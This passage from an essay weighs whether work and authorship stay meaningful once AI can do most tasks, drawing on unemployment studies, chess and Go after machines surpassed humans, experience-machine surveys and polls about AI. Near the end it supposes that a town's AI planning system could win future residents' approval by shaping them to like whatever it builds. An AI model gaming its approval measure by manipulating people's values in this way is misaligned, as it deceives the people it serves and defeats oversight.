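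The reverse experiment later took place in Marienthal. From October 2020 to March 2024, the Austrian employment service offered a job to everyone in the municipality who had been unemployed for a year or was likely to be. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, split the 62 initial participants at random into two groups, one of which started four months after the other. The people already working had more structure in their days, more social contact and a stronger sense of collective purpose than those still waiting, and they felt more recognised by others. Most of these gains persisted in later years.

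The participants' incomes also rose, so the results don't separate the effects of work from those of money the way the refugee experiment does. Most participants worked for a social enterprise on projects for the municipality, in jobs designed to suit them. They benefited from the work even though no employer had been looking for anyone to do it, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to create roles in a world where few arise by themselves. But the participants could presumably see some use in their projects, and no machine was available to do them better and much faster.

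### People who could afford to stop

Lottery winners gain money without losing their jobs. A much-cited 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues compared 22 American winners with 22 people who had not won and found no significant difference in happiness, but a study that small could easily miss a real effect. In 2020, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini published a survey of more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players, conducted between five and 22 years after the draw. Large prizes had made winners more satisfied with their lives than comparable players were, and the difference showed no sign of fading. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller.

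Most lottery winners carried on working. In a 2017 study of Swedish lotteries, Cesarini and colleagues found that winners' annual earnings fell by about 1% of the prize, so someone who won $100,000 would earn roughly $1,000 less a year. Richard Arvey, Itzhak Harpaz and Hui Liao surveyed 117 American winners for a 2004 paper and found that about 85% had gone on working. Winners may value work for its own sake, but few of the Swedish prizes were large enough to live on for decades, and a winner who quits also leaves her colleagues and may find it hard to return.

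Recent trials of unconditional cash have given people smaller sums for longer. The largest American trial, which Sam Altman helped to fund, gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that the first group worked one to two hours a week less than the second and spent most of the extra time on leisure. Their stress fell at first, but the improvement in mental health had disappeared by the second year.

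In Germany, 107 people living alone received €1,200 a month for three years, ending in 2024. They kept working about 40 hours a week, much like the comparison group, and were more satisfied with their lives. Finland paid €560 a month to 2,000 unemployed people in 2017 and 2018. They rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for other unemployed people, but only 31% of them and 20% of the comparison group answered the survey.

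None of these trials created a leisured class. Participants knew that the payments would stop, so anyone who gave up a career would have needed another one three years later. The trials show that most people don't stop working as soon as they receive a modest unconditional income, but not how people would live if nobody wanted their work.

### Income and reported meaning

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) writes that doubling someone's income raises how she rates her life by about the same amount whether she is rich or poor, but that people's reports of meaning and purpose don't follow income growth in the same way. If he is right, people made rich by AI could be very satisfied with their lives and still have little sense of purpose.

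Frey credits the point about meaning to the economist Betsey Stevenson. Her earlier work with Justin Wolfers supports the other half of his comparison, since they found that life satisfaction keeps rising with income even in rich countries. The best-known evidence about meaning comes from the psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener, who in 2014 published an analysis of polls from 132 countries. Pollsters had asked people whether they felt their lives had an important purpose or meaning. People in poor countries were more likely to say yes than people in rich ones, though they were less satisfied with their lives.

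Oishi and Diener found that religion accounted for much of this difference, because people in poorer countries were more religious. People in a country that grows richer but stays religious might therefore lose no meaning. Oishi and Diener also compared countries at one time, so their data don't show what happens as a country grows richer. We can't learn much about losing work from this comparison either, since most people in both rich and poor countries have to work. Frey also claims that joblessness harms mental health even when the lost income is fully replaced. That claim is more relevant to Nina, and the refugee experiment gives it some support.

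The link between work and meaning also varies widely. In *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI*, Susskind (2023) reviews the evidence and concludes that only some people care about meaningful work and that only some jobs provide it. In one survey of 17 rich countries, a quarter of adults mentioned their occupation when asked what gave their lives meaning. In Britain, almost 40% of people think their work makes no meaningful contribution to the world. Attitudes have also changed over time. In ancient Thebes, a man could not hold office unless he had kept out of trade for ten years.

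### Out of work while others work

Susskind doubts that even sound findings about unemployment would carry over to a world where most adults have no job, because researchers have studied people in societies built around work. An unemployed man in Leeds has difficulties that Nina would not have. He has to explain at parties why he has no job, his friends are at work during the week, and he may have to prove to an official every fortnight that he is looking for a job.

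Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb used German surveys that follow the same people for years, and reported in 2014 that unemployed people became much more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement. Their days had presumably changed very little, but nobody expected them to work any more. People who retired from a job showed no such jump. Andrew Clark found in British data that losing a job hurt people less if many others around them were also unemployed.

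These findings suggest that much of the misery of unemployment comes from falling short of what other people expect. But those expectations may persist even when jobs become scarce. Joblessness has been very common in South Africa for decades, yet when Hannah Dawson and Liz Fouksman interviewed unemployed South Africans, they found that many still thought people should work for their income.

Even a small amount of work may supply whatever else people lose. In a 2019 analysis of British surveys covering more than 70,000 people, Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues found that moving from unemployment into paid work of up to eight hours a week was associated with a fall of about 30% in the risk of poor mental health, with no further benefit from longer hours. People who find a job may differ from those who don't, so the job may not have caused all of the fall. If it did, Knell and Rüther's proposal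 to share out care work in small part-time jobs looks more promising, since someone who spent two hours with a lonely neighbour would not need to fill the rest of the week with work. But the people doing this work would still have to see it as a real job.

### Chess after Deep Blue

Dora lost her job and the use of her skill on the same day. Chess players have lost only their standing as the best at chess, so their case shows more clearly what it is like when a machine is better at what you do.

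IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, and an ordinary phone can now play better than any human. Yet the website Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022 and 200 million in 2025. These figures count every account ever opened, including those of people who tried the game once. About ten million members used the site on a single day in January 2023, which is a better guide to how many people play. There is no comparable figure for 1997, when hardly anyone played online. The number of players with an international rating has also grown enormously, but the international federation lowered the rating needed to join the list.

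The growth owes a lot to the pandemic and to *The Queen's Gambit*, a 2020 television series, so it doesn't show that Deep Blue made chess popular. But if people had needed to believe that humans were the best players, the game should have declined, and it didn't. Machines have even helped in some ways. A beginner with no chess club nearby can find an opponent of her own strength at any hour, and a program can show her her mistakes afterwards.

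The change has been less welcome in top-level chess. A reader who commented on Lederman's essay complained that the world championship has become less interesting because computers have made it largely a contest of technical preparation. Two grandmasters may play twenty moves that their computers found before either has to work one out during the game. Some players have turned to a version in which the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order, which makes most of this preparation useless. In Suits's terms, players changed the rules to restore an obstacle that computers had removed.

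### Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol four games to one. Lee had been among the best players in the world for more than a decade. He retired in November 2019, at 36, and explained that even if he became the best human player, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". In a later interview he said that losing to AI had in a sense meant that his entire world was collapsing, and that he could no longer enjoy the game.

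Lee had other reasons to retire, including a long dispute with the Korean Go association, but there is no good reason to doubt that AI was the main one, as he said. He had learned Go as an art, and he said AI had largely ended the awe people once felt for originality and creativity. He seems to have cared about finding the best moves, and about people looking to players like him to find them. A machine could take over that role even though he was still free to play.

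Other professionals kept competing, and their play improved. In a 2023 study, Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program to estimate the chance of winning after each move and after the move the program preferred, and counted a smaller gap between the two as a better decision. The quality of play had changed little for decades, but it rose noticeably after programs began to beat people.

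One explanation is that players were memorising the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues also looked for the point in each game when a player made a move that nobody had made in the same position before. Such moves became more common after AI arrived, and they were better than earlier novel moves. Players seem to have learned to break with tradition, though a move that is new in the records of human games may still come from a program the player studied at home.

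The study measures how well people play, and players can improve at a game they have stopped loving. It also leaves out everyone who quit. Go has not had a boom like the one in chess. Myongji University in South Korea, which had offered a degree in Go since the 1990s, decided in 2024 to close the department. The game had been losing young Koreans to video games long before AlphaGo, so AI is not solely responsible for the decline. Still, Go is a reason not to assume that other activities will stay as popular as chess after machines master them.

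### Mathematics in late 2026

Mathematicians now face a similar change, and they could lose more than a title. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a collection of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web, OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors. They include a claimed proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry.

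For now, most of these results are claims for mathematicians to examine. Even when a computer has checked a proof, a person has to make sure that the formal statement matches the intended claim. One referee spending two weeks on each manuscript would need about 28 years to finish. The release therefore gives mathematicians plenty to do, but much of it is checking, and few of them entered the field to do that. They may not be needed for checking much longer either.

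In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), G. H. Hardy names three main motives for research: curiosity, pride in doing the work well, and ambition for reputation and what comes with it. AI affects each differently. A curious mathematician should be delighted if a machine settles a question that has bothered her for years, at least if she can follow the answer. She can still take pride in her work, as chess players do in theirs, if she compares herself with other people. Ambition is the motive most at risk, because the world has little reason to honour her for a theorem a machine could have proved overnight.

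William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal, wrote in 2010 that "the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding", and he thought that proving theorems was never the point. He had earlier discussed the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer that worked through nearly 2,000 cases. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof because, Thurston thought, they wanted to understand why the theorem was true and couldn't learn that from a long list of cases. He thought doubts about whether the proof was correct had little to do with it.

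Another Fields medallist, Akshay Venkatesh, expects mechanisation to change people's idea of what mathematics is. Lederman takes him to suggest that the subject might become less about getting answers and more about human understanding, or the special certainty a proof gives. On this view, 722 correct manuscripts that nobody has read have added little to mathematics so far.

Thurston's view gives a reason to go on studying mathematics, but not clearly a reason to go on doing research. If machines learn to explain their proofs well, a mathematician could gain more understanding from a morning's reading than from a year's work on her own problem, and on Thurston's view she would do better to read. Some would answer that they never understand a proof until they have struggled with the problem themselves. That is true of many students, which is why teachers set exercises they already know the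 answers to. Research might survive for the same reason, as a very hard exercise.

Mathematics could remain meaningful to those who love it and still lose most of its jobs, because mathematicians are paid differently from chess players. Chess has always had far more amateurs than professionals, and the professionals live partly on the interest of people who play for fun. Universities pay mathematicians to teach and produce results, and very few people will pay to watch them work.

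### Performance and product

Frey thinks that meaning can survive in activities that are social and physical and have a tradition of amateurs, but not where it came entirely from professional prestige or economic necessity, as in back-office accounting. He notes that people kept playing chess after computers surpassed them, and that they still run and build furniture. The reader who complained about the chess championship makes a similar distinction. He says we watch a high-jumper to see a human being jump, but with art and other intellectual work people want the finished product.

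This is close to Aristotle's distinction between doing and making, and it fits most of these cases. Bookkeeping is a means to a set of accounts, which a machine could produce instead, whereas people play chess for its own sake. The distinction explains why millions of people still play chess, even though machines outperform them by a wider margin than they outperform bookkeepers, and why almost nobody does bookkeeping for fun.

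But what people lose when machines master an activity depends on the person as well as the activity. Go is as much a performance as chess, yet Lee gave it up because he valued it partly for its product, the best move anyone could find. His human opponents may have valued the contest and lost much less. A mathematician who wants to understand why something is true is in a better position than one who wants to be the first to prove it. In art, someone buying a poster for the bathroom wants the picture itself, while a mother wants a drawing because her son made it.

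An audience and a performer can also value different things. Spectators at a chess tournament may enjoy the suspense as much as they would have in 1980, even if the players find their preparation tedious. A translator may love searching for the right word, while her publisher wants a readable novel by March. She can go on translating in the evenings, as Dora can go on writing timetables, but she loses a reader who is waiting for her version.

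The line can move over time. Hand-knitting was once a trade in which many poor families in England earned their living, and machines gradually took it over. Those families knitted mainly out of economic necessity, so by Frey's test knitting should have died out. Yet millions of people now knit for pleasure, knowing that a shop would sell them a better jumper for less than the price of the wool. When a reader objected that people want products from art, Lederman replied that people might change what they value in it. Knitting shows that such a change can happen, even with dull and badly paid work.

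Knitting took a long time to become a hobby, however, and the change didn't help the knitters who lost their living. Most of the people who took it up for pleasure had not been knitters by trade. Hobby knitters also give away many of their scarves and jumpers, often to someone who is cold, and they usually knit after a day spent doing something that other people needed.

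## Surveys of what people say they value

Researchers can also describe an unfamiliar life and ask people whether they would choose it. They have often asked about Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary tank in which a person would have simulated experiences. Nozick expected his readers to refuse it.

### Refusing the machine

In surveys, most people refuse Nozick's experience machine. The philosopher Dan Weijers gave Nozick's original description to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality (*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 2013). Mousa reports in *Experience machines* (2024) that about 70% of participants refused in a similar test by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven.

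People who refuse to plug in to Nozick's experience machine don't always do so for the reasons he had in mind. About a third of the students who refused in Weijers's test ignored the rules of the example, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Some mentioned their responsibilities to other people, although Nozick had said that everyone else could plug in too. Another 9% thought it would be depressing to come out every two years and choose again. Nozick avoided that problem in his 1989 version by asking about plugging in for life.

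Felipe De Brigard found a more serious difficulty by reversing the choice. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked undergraduates who had never studied philosophy to imagine a stranger at the door telling them that, because of a mix-up, their whole life so far has been a computer program running in an experience machine. The stranger then asks whether they want to be unplugged.

De Brigard varied what he told groups of 24 students about their real lives outside the simulation. Of those told nothing, 54% chose reality. Of those told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, 13% (three students) did. Of those told they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, half did.

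The Monaco result is the hardest for Nozick to explain. Leaving would have given these students contact with reality and presumably a more enjoyable life, so anyone who cared only about those two things should have left. De Brigard attributes their answers to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. On this account, people want to stay where they think or imagine they already are, whether that is reality or a machine. If the same bias produced both answers, the refusals Nozick predicted are little evidence of whether people value reality. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life already find meaning in simulated experiences.

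De Brigard's groups were small. If 13 of 24 students choose to leave, the true share among similar students could easily be from a third to three-quarters. Staying isn't always irrational either. A woman can reasonably refuse to exchange her husband for a richer one, and a student who left for Monaco would lose the only mother she had ever known, even if that mother was a program.

Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tested how much such attachments matter. He offered 140 Americans online a place in an experience machine, and 42% said that accepting would be best for them. Another 101 people read the same offer but were told that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines, and 68% said they should accept. Much of the apparent preference for reality may therefore be attachment to particular people, though the second group may also just have disliked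 the idea of being left behind alone.

### Boris

In his earlier study, Weijers had tried to remove the pull of the present one step at a time.

| Version | Share favouring the machine |
|---|---|
| Nozick's original | 16% |
| Clearer wording, choosing for oneself | about 32% |
| Choosing for a stranger | about 44% |
| Choosing for a stranger who has already spent half his life in a machine | 55% |

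In the last version, the stranger, Boris, has just found out that someone has been switching him between reality and a machine all his life, and that nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now pick one for good, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers told the students to ignore the effects on Boris's family and on society, and asked what would be best for Boris. A small majority of the 77 students chose the machine.

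Choosing for someone else may remove a bias, but it may also make people care less about things like whether that person's friendships are real. Guido Löhr notes in *The experience machine and the expertise defense* that some people who refuse the experience machine for themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it. He also tested philosophers and found similar inconsistencies among them.

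Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, accepts Weijers's result but not his conclusion that it leaves Nozick's argument with little force. Someone who values living a real life will still choose the machine if she values the extra pleasure more. In Weijers's story the machine offers a great deal of extra pleasure, so all the students who chose it for Boris could have believed that reality matters. De Brigard's figures fit this too, since far more of his students chose to leave the machine for Monaco than for prison.

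Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, which makes *d* zero. Of 81 people surveyed online, 73 said Boris should choose reality. Seven of the other eight had apparently either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this study badly flawed because people couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. That seems too harsh, because Rowland also asked them to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A bigger limitation is that when *d* is zero, even a very slight preference for reality decides the choice. Rowland's result is therefore good evidence that most people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much. Weijers's result suggests that many would give up reality for enough pleasure.

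The dissenters' argument depends on people valuing agency, which isn't the same as valuing reality. A change in Weijers's wording hints at how much they do. In 2011, he told students that people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions", and 60% of 124 students chose it for Boris. In the later version, he said that people only felt as if they made such decisions, and 55% chose the machine. The loss of real agency seems to have put off very few students, but the groups came from different years and were too small to reveal a modest effect.

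Hindriks and Douven's comparison with pills is more encouraging for the dissenters. About 70% of people refused the machine, but 53% would take a pill that gave them similar experiences while they stayed in the world, and 89% would take one that improved their abilities without changing how they perceived reality. Some of this difference may arise only because people find a pill less alarming than a tank. Still, help was most popular when it left people to act for themselves. An AI tutor is like the pill for abilities, because the pupil can do more afterwards. The town's planning system is more like Nozick's result machine, which produces whatever its user would have produced, and none of these studies asked people whether they would use such a machine.

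### What people want AI to do

AI systems already do part of many people's work, so surveys about AI can ask about something closer to the town. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports interviews with 80,508 people with Claude accounts in 159 countries. A version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, conducted the interviews during one week in December 2025, and Claude then sorted the answers into categories. The sample leaves out people who dislike AI too much to use it, and some participants may have been polite about the interviewer.

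The interviewer asked participants what they would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand. The largest group, 19%, most wanted to do better at work, usually by handing routine tasks to AI. About 14% wanted personal growth or better wellbeing, and a similar share wanted help running their lives. Another 11% wanted more time for family and leisure. Many first mentioned productivity, then talked about life outside work when the interviewer asked why it mattered. An office worker in Colombia was pleased to have spent part of a Tuesday cooking with their mother instead of finishing tasks.

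These users want AI to take over some activities so that they can spend more time on others, such as cooking with their mother, which they wouldn't want a machine to do for them. One person in Germany complained that AI was doing the painting and poetry while people were left with the chores, when it should be cleaning the windows and emptying the dishwasher to give people time for art.

In a smaller project, Anthropic interviewed 1,250 professionals, including 125 in creative jobs. All 125 said they wanted to stay in control of what they made, though many admitted that AI sometimes made the creative decisions.

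In June 2025 the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, asked about 5,000 American adults from the general public what part AI should play in various tasks. About three-quarters would give it at least a small part in forecasting the weather, and two-thirds would in developing medicines. But 73% wanted it to play no part in advising people about their faith in God, and about two-thirds said the same about judging whether two people could fall in love.

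The dissenters might conclude that people want to keep the most personal matters for themselves, but respondents may also have doubted the machine's competence, thinking it knows nothing about God or love. To separate these explanations, Pew would have had to ask about a machine that gave excellent advice on both subjects.

### Abilities and purpose

In the same survey, 53% of Americans expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, and only 16% expected it to make them better. Half thought it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 5% who thought it would help. Adults under 30 were more pessimistic on both questions than those over 65, although younger people use AI more.

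Anthropic's users were more hopeful about their abilities. A third mentioned that AI helped people learn, while 17% worried that people would stop thinking for themselves. Most of those who mentioned learning had experienced the benefit, and just under half of those who worried had seen the harm firsthand.

Answers varied widely by occupation. Among teachers, 24% reported signs that people were losing the ability to think for themselves, presumably in their pupils. So did 16% of students, but only 4% of tradespeople, 45% of whom said AI had helped them learn. Anthropic suggests that AI may help most when people have chosen to learn something, and that people in schools are more likely to use it as a shortcut. If so, Nina might learn a great deal in a world with no exams, though the tradespeople presumably also had work in which they could use what they learned.

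### Worries that would survive success

Most surveys mix the dissenters' complaint with other worries. One way to separate them is to ask which worries would remain if AI never made mistakes, nobody could misuse it, and everyone had a comfortable income with or without a job.

Anthropic's interviewer asked people how AI might develop in ways that went against what they valued. The most common worries were unreliability (27%) and jobs and the economy (22%). Others mentioned surveillance, misinformation or weak regulation. Nearly all of these worries would go away under those assumptions, but some people who fear for their jobs would miss the work as well as the wages.

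About 12% worried about losing meaning or creative work. One of them, a Colombian once known as an excellent writer in Spanish, asked why anyone would bother now. This worry is close to what Danaher and Nyholm call an achievement gap, which better AI would widen.

The other relevant categories are harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that 22% were worried about autonomy and agency, but this category includes AI acting without oversight, people becoming passive, and pressure to use AI against one's will. Only the fear of passivity clearly matches the dissenters' complaint, and the published figure doesn't show how many people had that in mind. A further 16% worried that people would lose their skills or the ability to think. A lawyer in Israel who uses AI to review contracts feared losing the ability to read them unaided. A perfect system would remove that worry if the lawyer wants the ability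 only in case the system fails, but not if reading and thinking are part of who the lawyer wants to be.

These percentages count people who raised a worry themselves, and on average they raised only two or three. More than 12% would probably agree that AI threatens meaning if asked directly, just as half of Pew's respondents agreed that it would harm creativity. But worry about jobs and the economy predicted people's overall attitude to AI better than any other worry. For most of these users, the loss of authorship doesn't seem to be the main reason for disliking AI.

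Distrust of AI companies is a separate objection. In an Anthropic survey of Americans, only 15% trusted these companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. On most questions, answers varied little with party, region or education. Someone who distrusts the companies might still be happy with an AI system owned by their town.

Acceptance of AI in government is just as hard to interpret. In 2021, before ChatGPT appeared, IE University in Madrid asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about giving some seats in their national parliament to an algorithm. About 51% of the Europeans were in favour, as were 75% of respondents in China, while 60% of Americans were against. Younger Europeans liked the idea much more than those over 55. Some of the supporters presumably had a low opinion of their politicians. They also weren't giving up much authorship of their own, since they would still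 have their votes. A voter could support replacing her member of parliament with an algorithm and still insist that the town consult her about the dairy.

### Differences between countries

In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, half of adults in the United States and in Italy were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16% in South Korea.

Anthropic's figures are rather different. About 35% of users in both North America and East Asia were not positive about AI overall, compared with 24% in sub-Saharan Africa. Surveying only users probably hides some national differences, because Americans who dislike AI may never open an account. Concern about loss of meaning was only slightly more common in East Asia (13%) than worldwide (about 12%), although Anthropic singles out the region for it. East Asia differed more clearly in how few users worried about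 surveillance or regulation.

The differences between richer and poorer regions are larger. About 18% of users in sub-Saharan Africa had no worries about AI, compared with 8% in North America. Anthropic suggests that AI may have taken over less work in poorer countries so far, and that people there tend to see new technology as a way to get ahead. An entrepreneur in Uganda who can't raise money from investors has good reason to care more about what AI lets her build than about whether it will eventually leave her with nothing to do. Authorship may matter just as much to her, since building a business is a way of exercising it.

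PsyPost's *Your psychological needs predict whether you will accept an AI companion* describes another large international study, which found big cultural differences in whether people would accept AI in various roles. The researchers warned that they couldn't show that their questions measured the same thing in every culture. They also asked only about hypothetical situations, a limitation shared by all surveys that ask people what they would accept. Experiments in which people pay real money for control are better evidence on that point, even though the sums are small.

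### Whose values should judge?

These answers are still reasonable evidence of what people value now. But an AI-run world might change those values, and the surveys contain hints of how. In Weijers's 2018 study, people who were interested in virtual reality or had recently felt depressed were more likely to choose the machine. He tested many possible influences, so some of these links could be due to chance. Mousa quotes Weijers's prediction that as people get used to virtual technology, they will care less whether something is virtual.

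A town's values could change even if no resident changed her mind. Suppose that 60% of the residents who remember the planning meetings want them back, but only 10% of those who don't remember them do. While nine-tenths of the town remember the meetings, 55% of residents want them back. Once only a fifth remember, that falls to 20%. A poll would then show that most residents are content with the system, and the dissenters would say they had feared this result.

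The present residents are the natural judges, since they have to decide about the handover and nobody can ask people who don't exist yet, but their values may be parochial. The ancient Thebans who kept tradesmen out of office would have been appalled by a city whose mayor still ran a grocer's shop, yet hardly anyone thinks they should have been able to prevent such a city.

Nina and her neighbours also have a strong claim, because they will have to live in the town. But the system may have helped to form their opinions. If it aims at the approval of future residents, it can score well either by building a town that people have good reason to like or by bringing up people to like whatever it builds. A poll of those residents couldn't show which it had done.

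Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum raised a similar problem about poverty: deprived people may adapt to their circumstances and report being satisfied with them. In *Which Problem of Adaptation?*, Willem van der Deijl (2017) distinguishes two arguments that this makes reported satisfaction a bad measure of well-being. Nina's case, too, could be worrying in more than one way. She might feel content while lacking something that matters, or she might say she is content because she has nothing to compare her life with. A better questionnaire could help with the lack of comparison, but it couldn't settle whether contentment is enough.

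John Stuart Mill proposed in *Utilitarianism* that the people to ask about two different kinds of pleasure are those who know both. In the town, these are Dora and others of her age, who have lived with the planning meetings and without them. They are the best witnesses available, but they formed their habits before the meetings ended, and after they die nobody will have lived both ways. The town could produce new witnesses by letting some residents run a district themselves for a few years, though the volunteers would probably like meetings more than most people do.

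How people came to hold their values also matters. If Nina has tried planning a street, listened to the dissenters and found the process dull, her opinion deserves considerable weight. It deserves less if she has heard since infancy that planning is for machines and has never seen anyone do it. The same test also applies to Dora, who learned to respect work in a society that needed workers.
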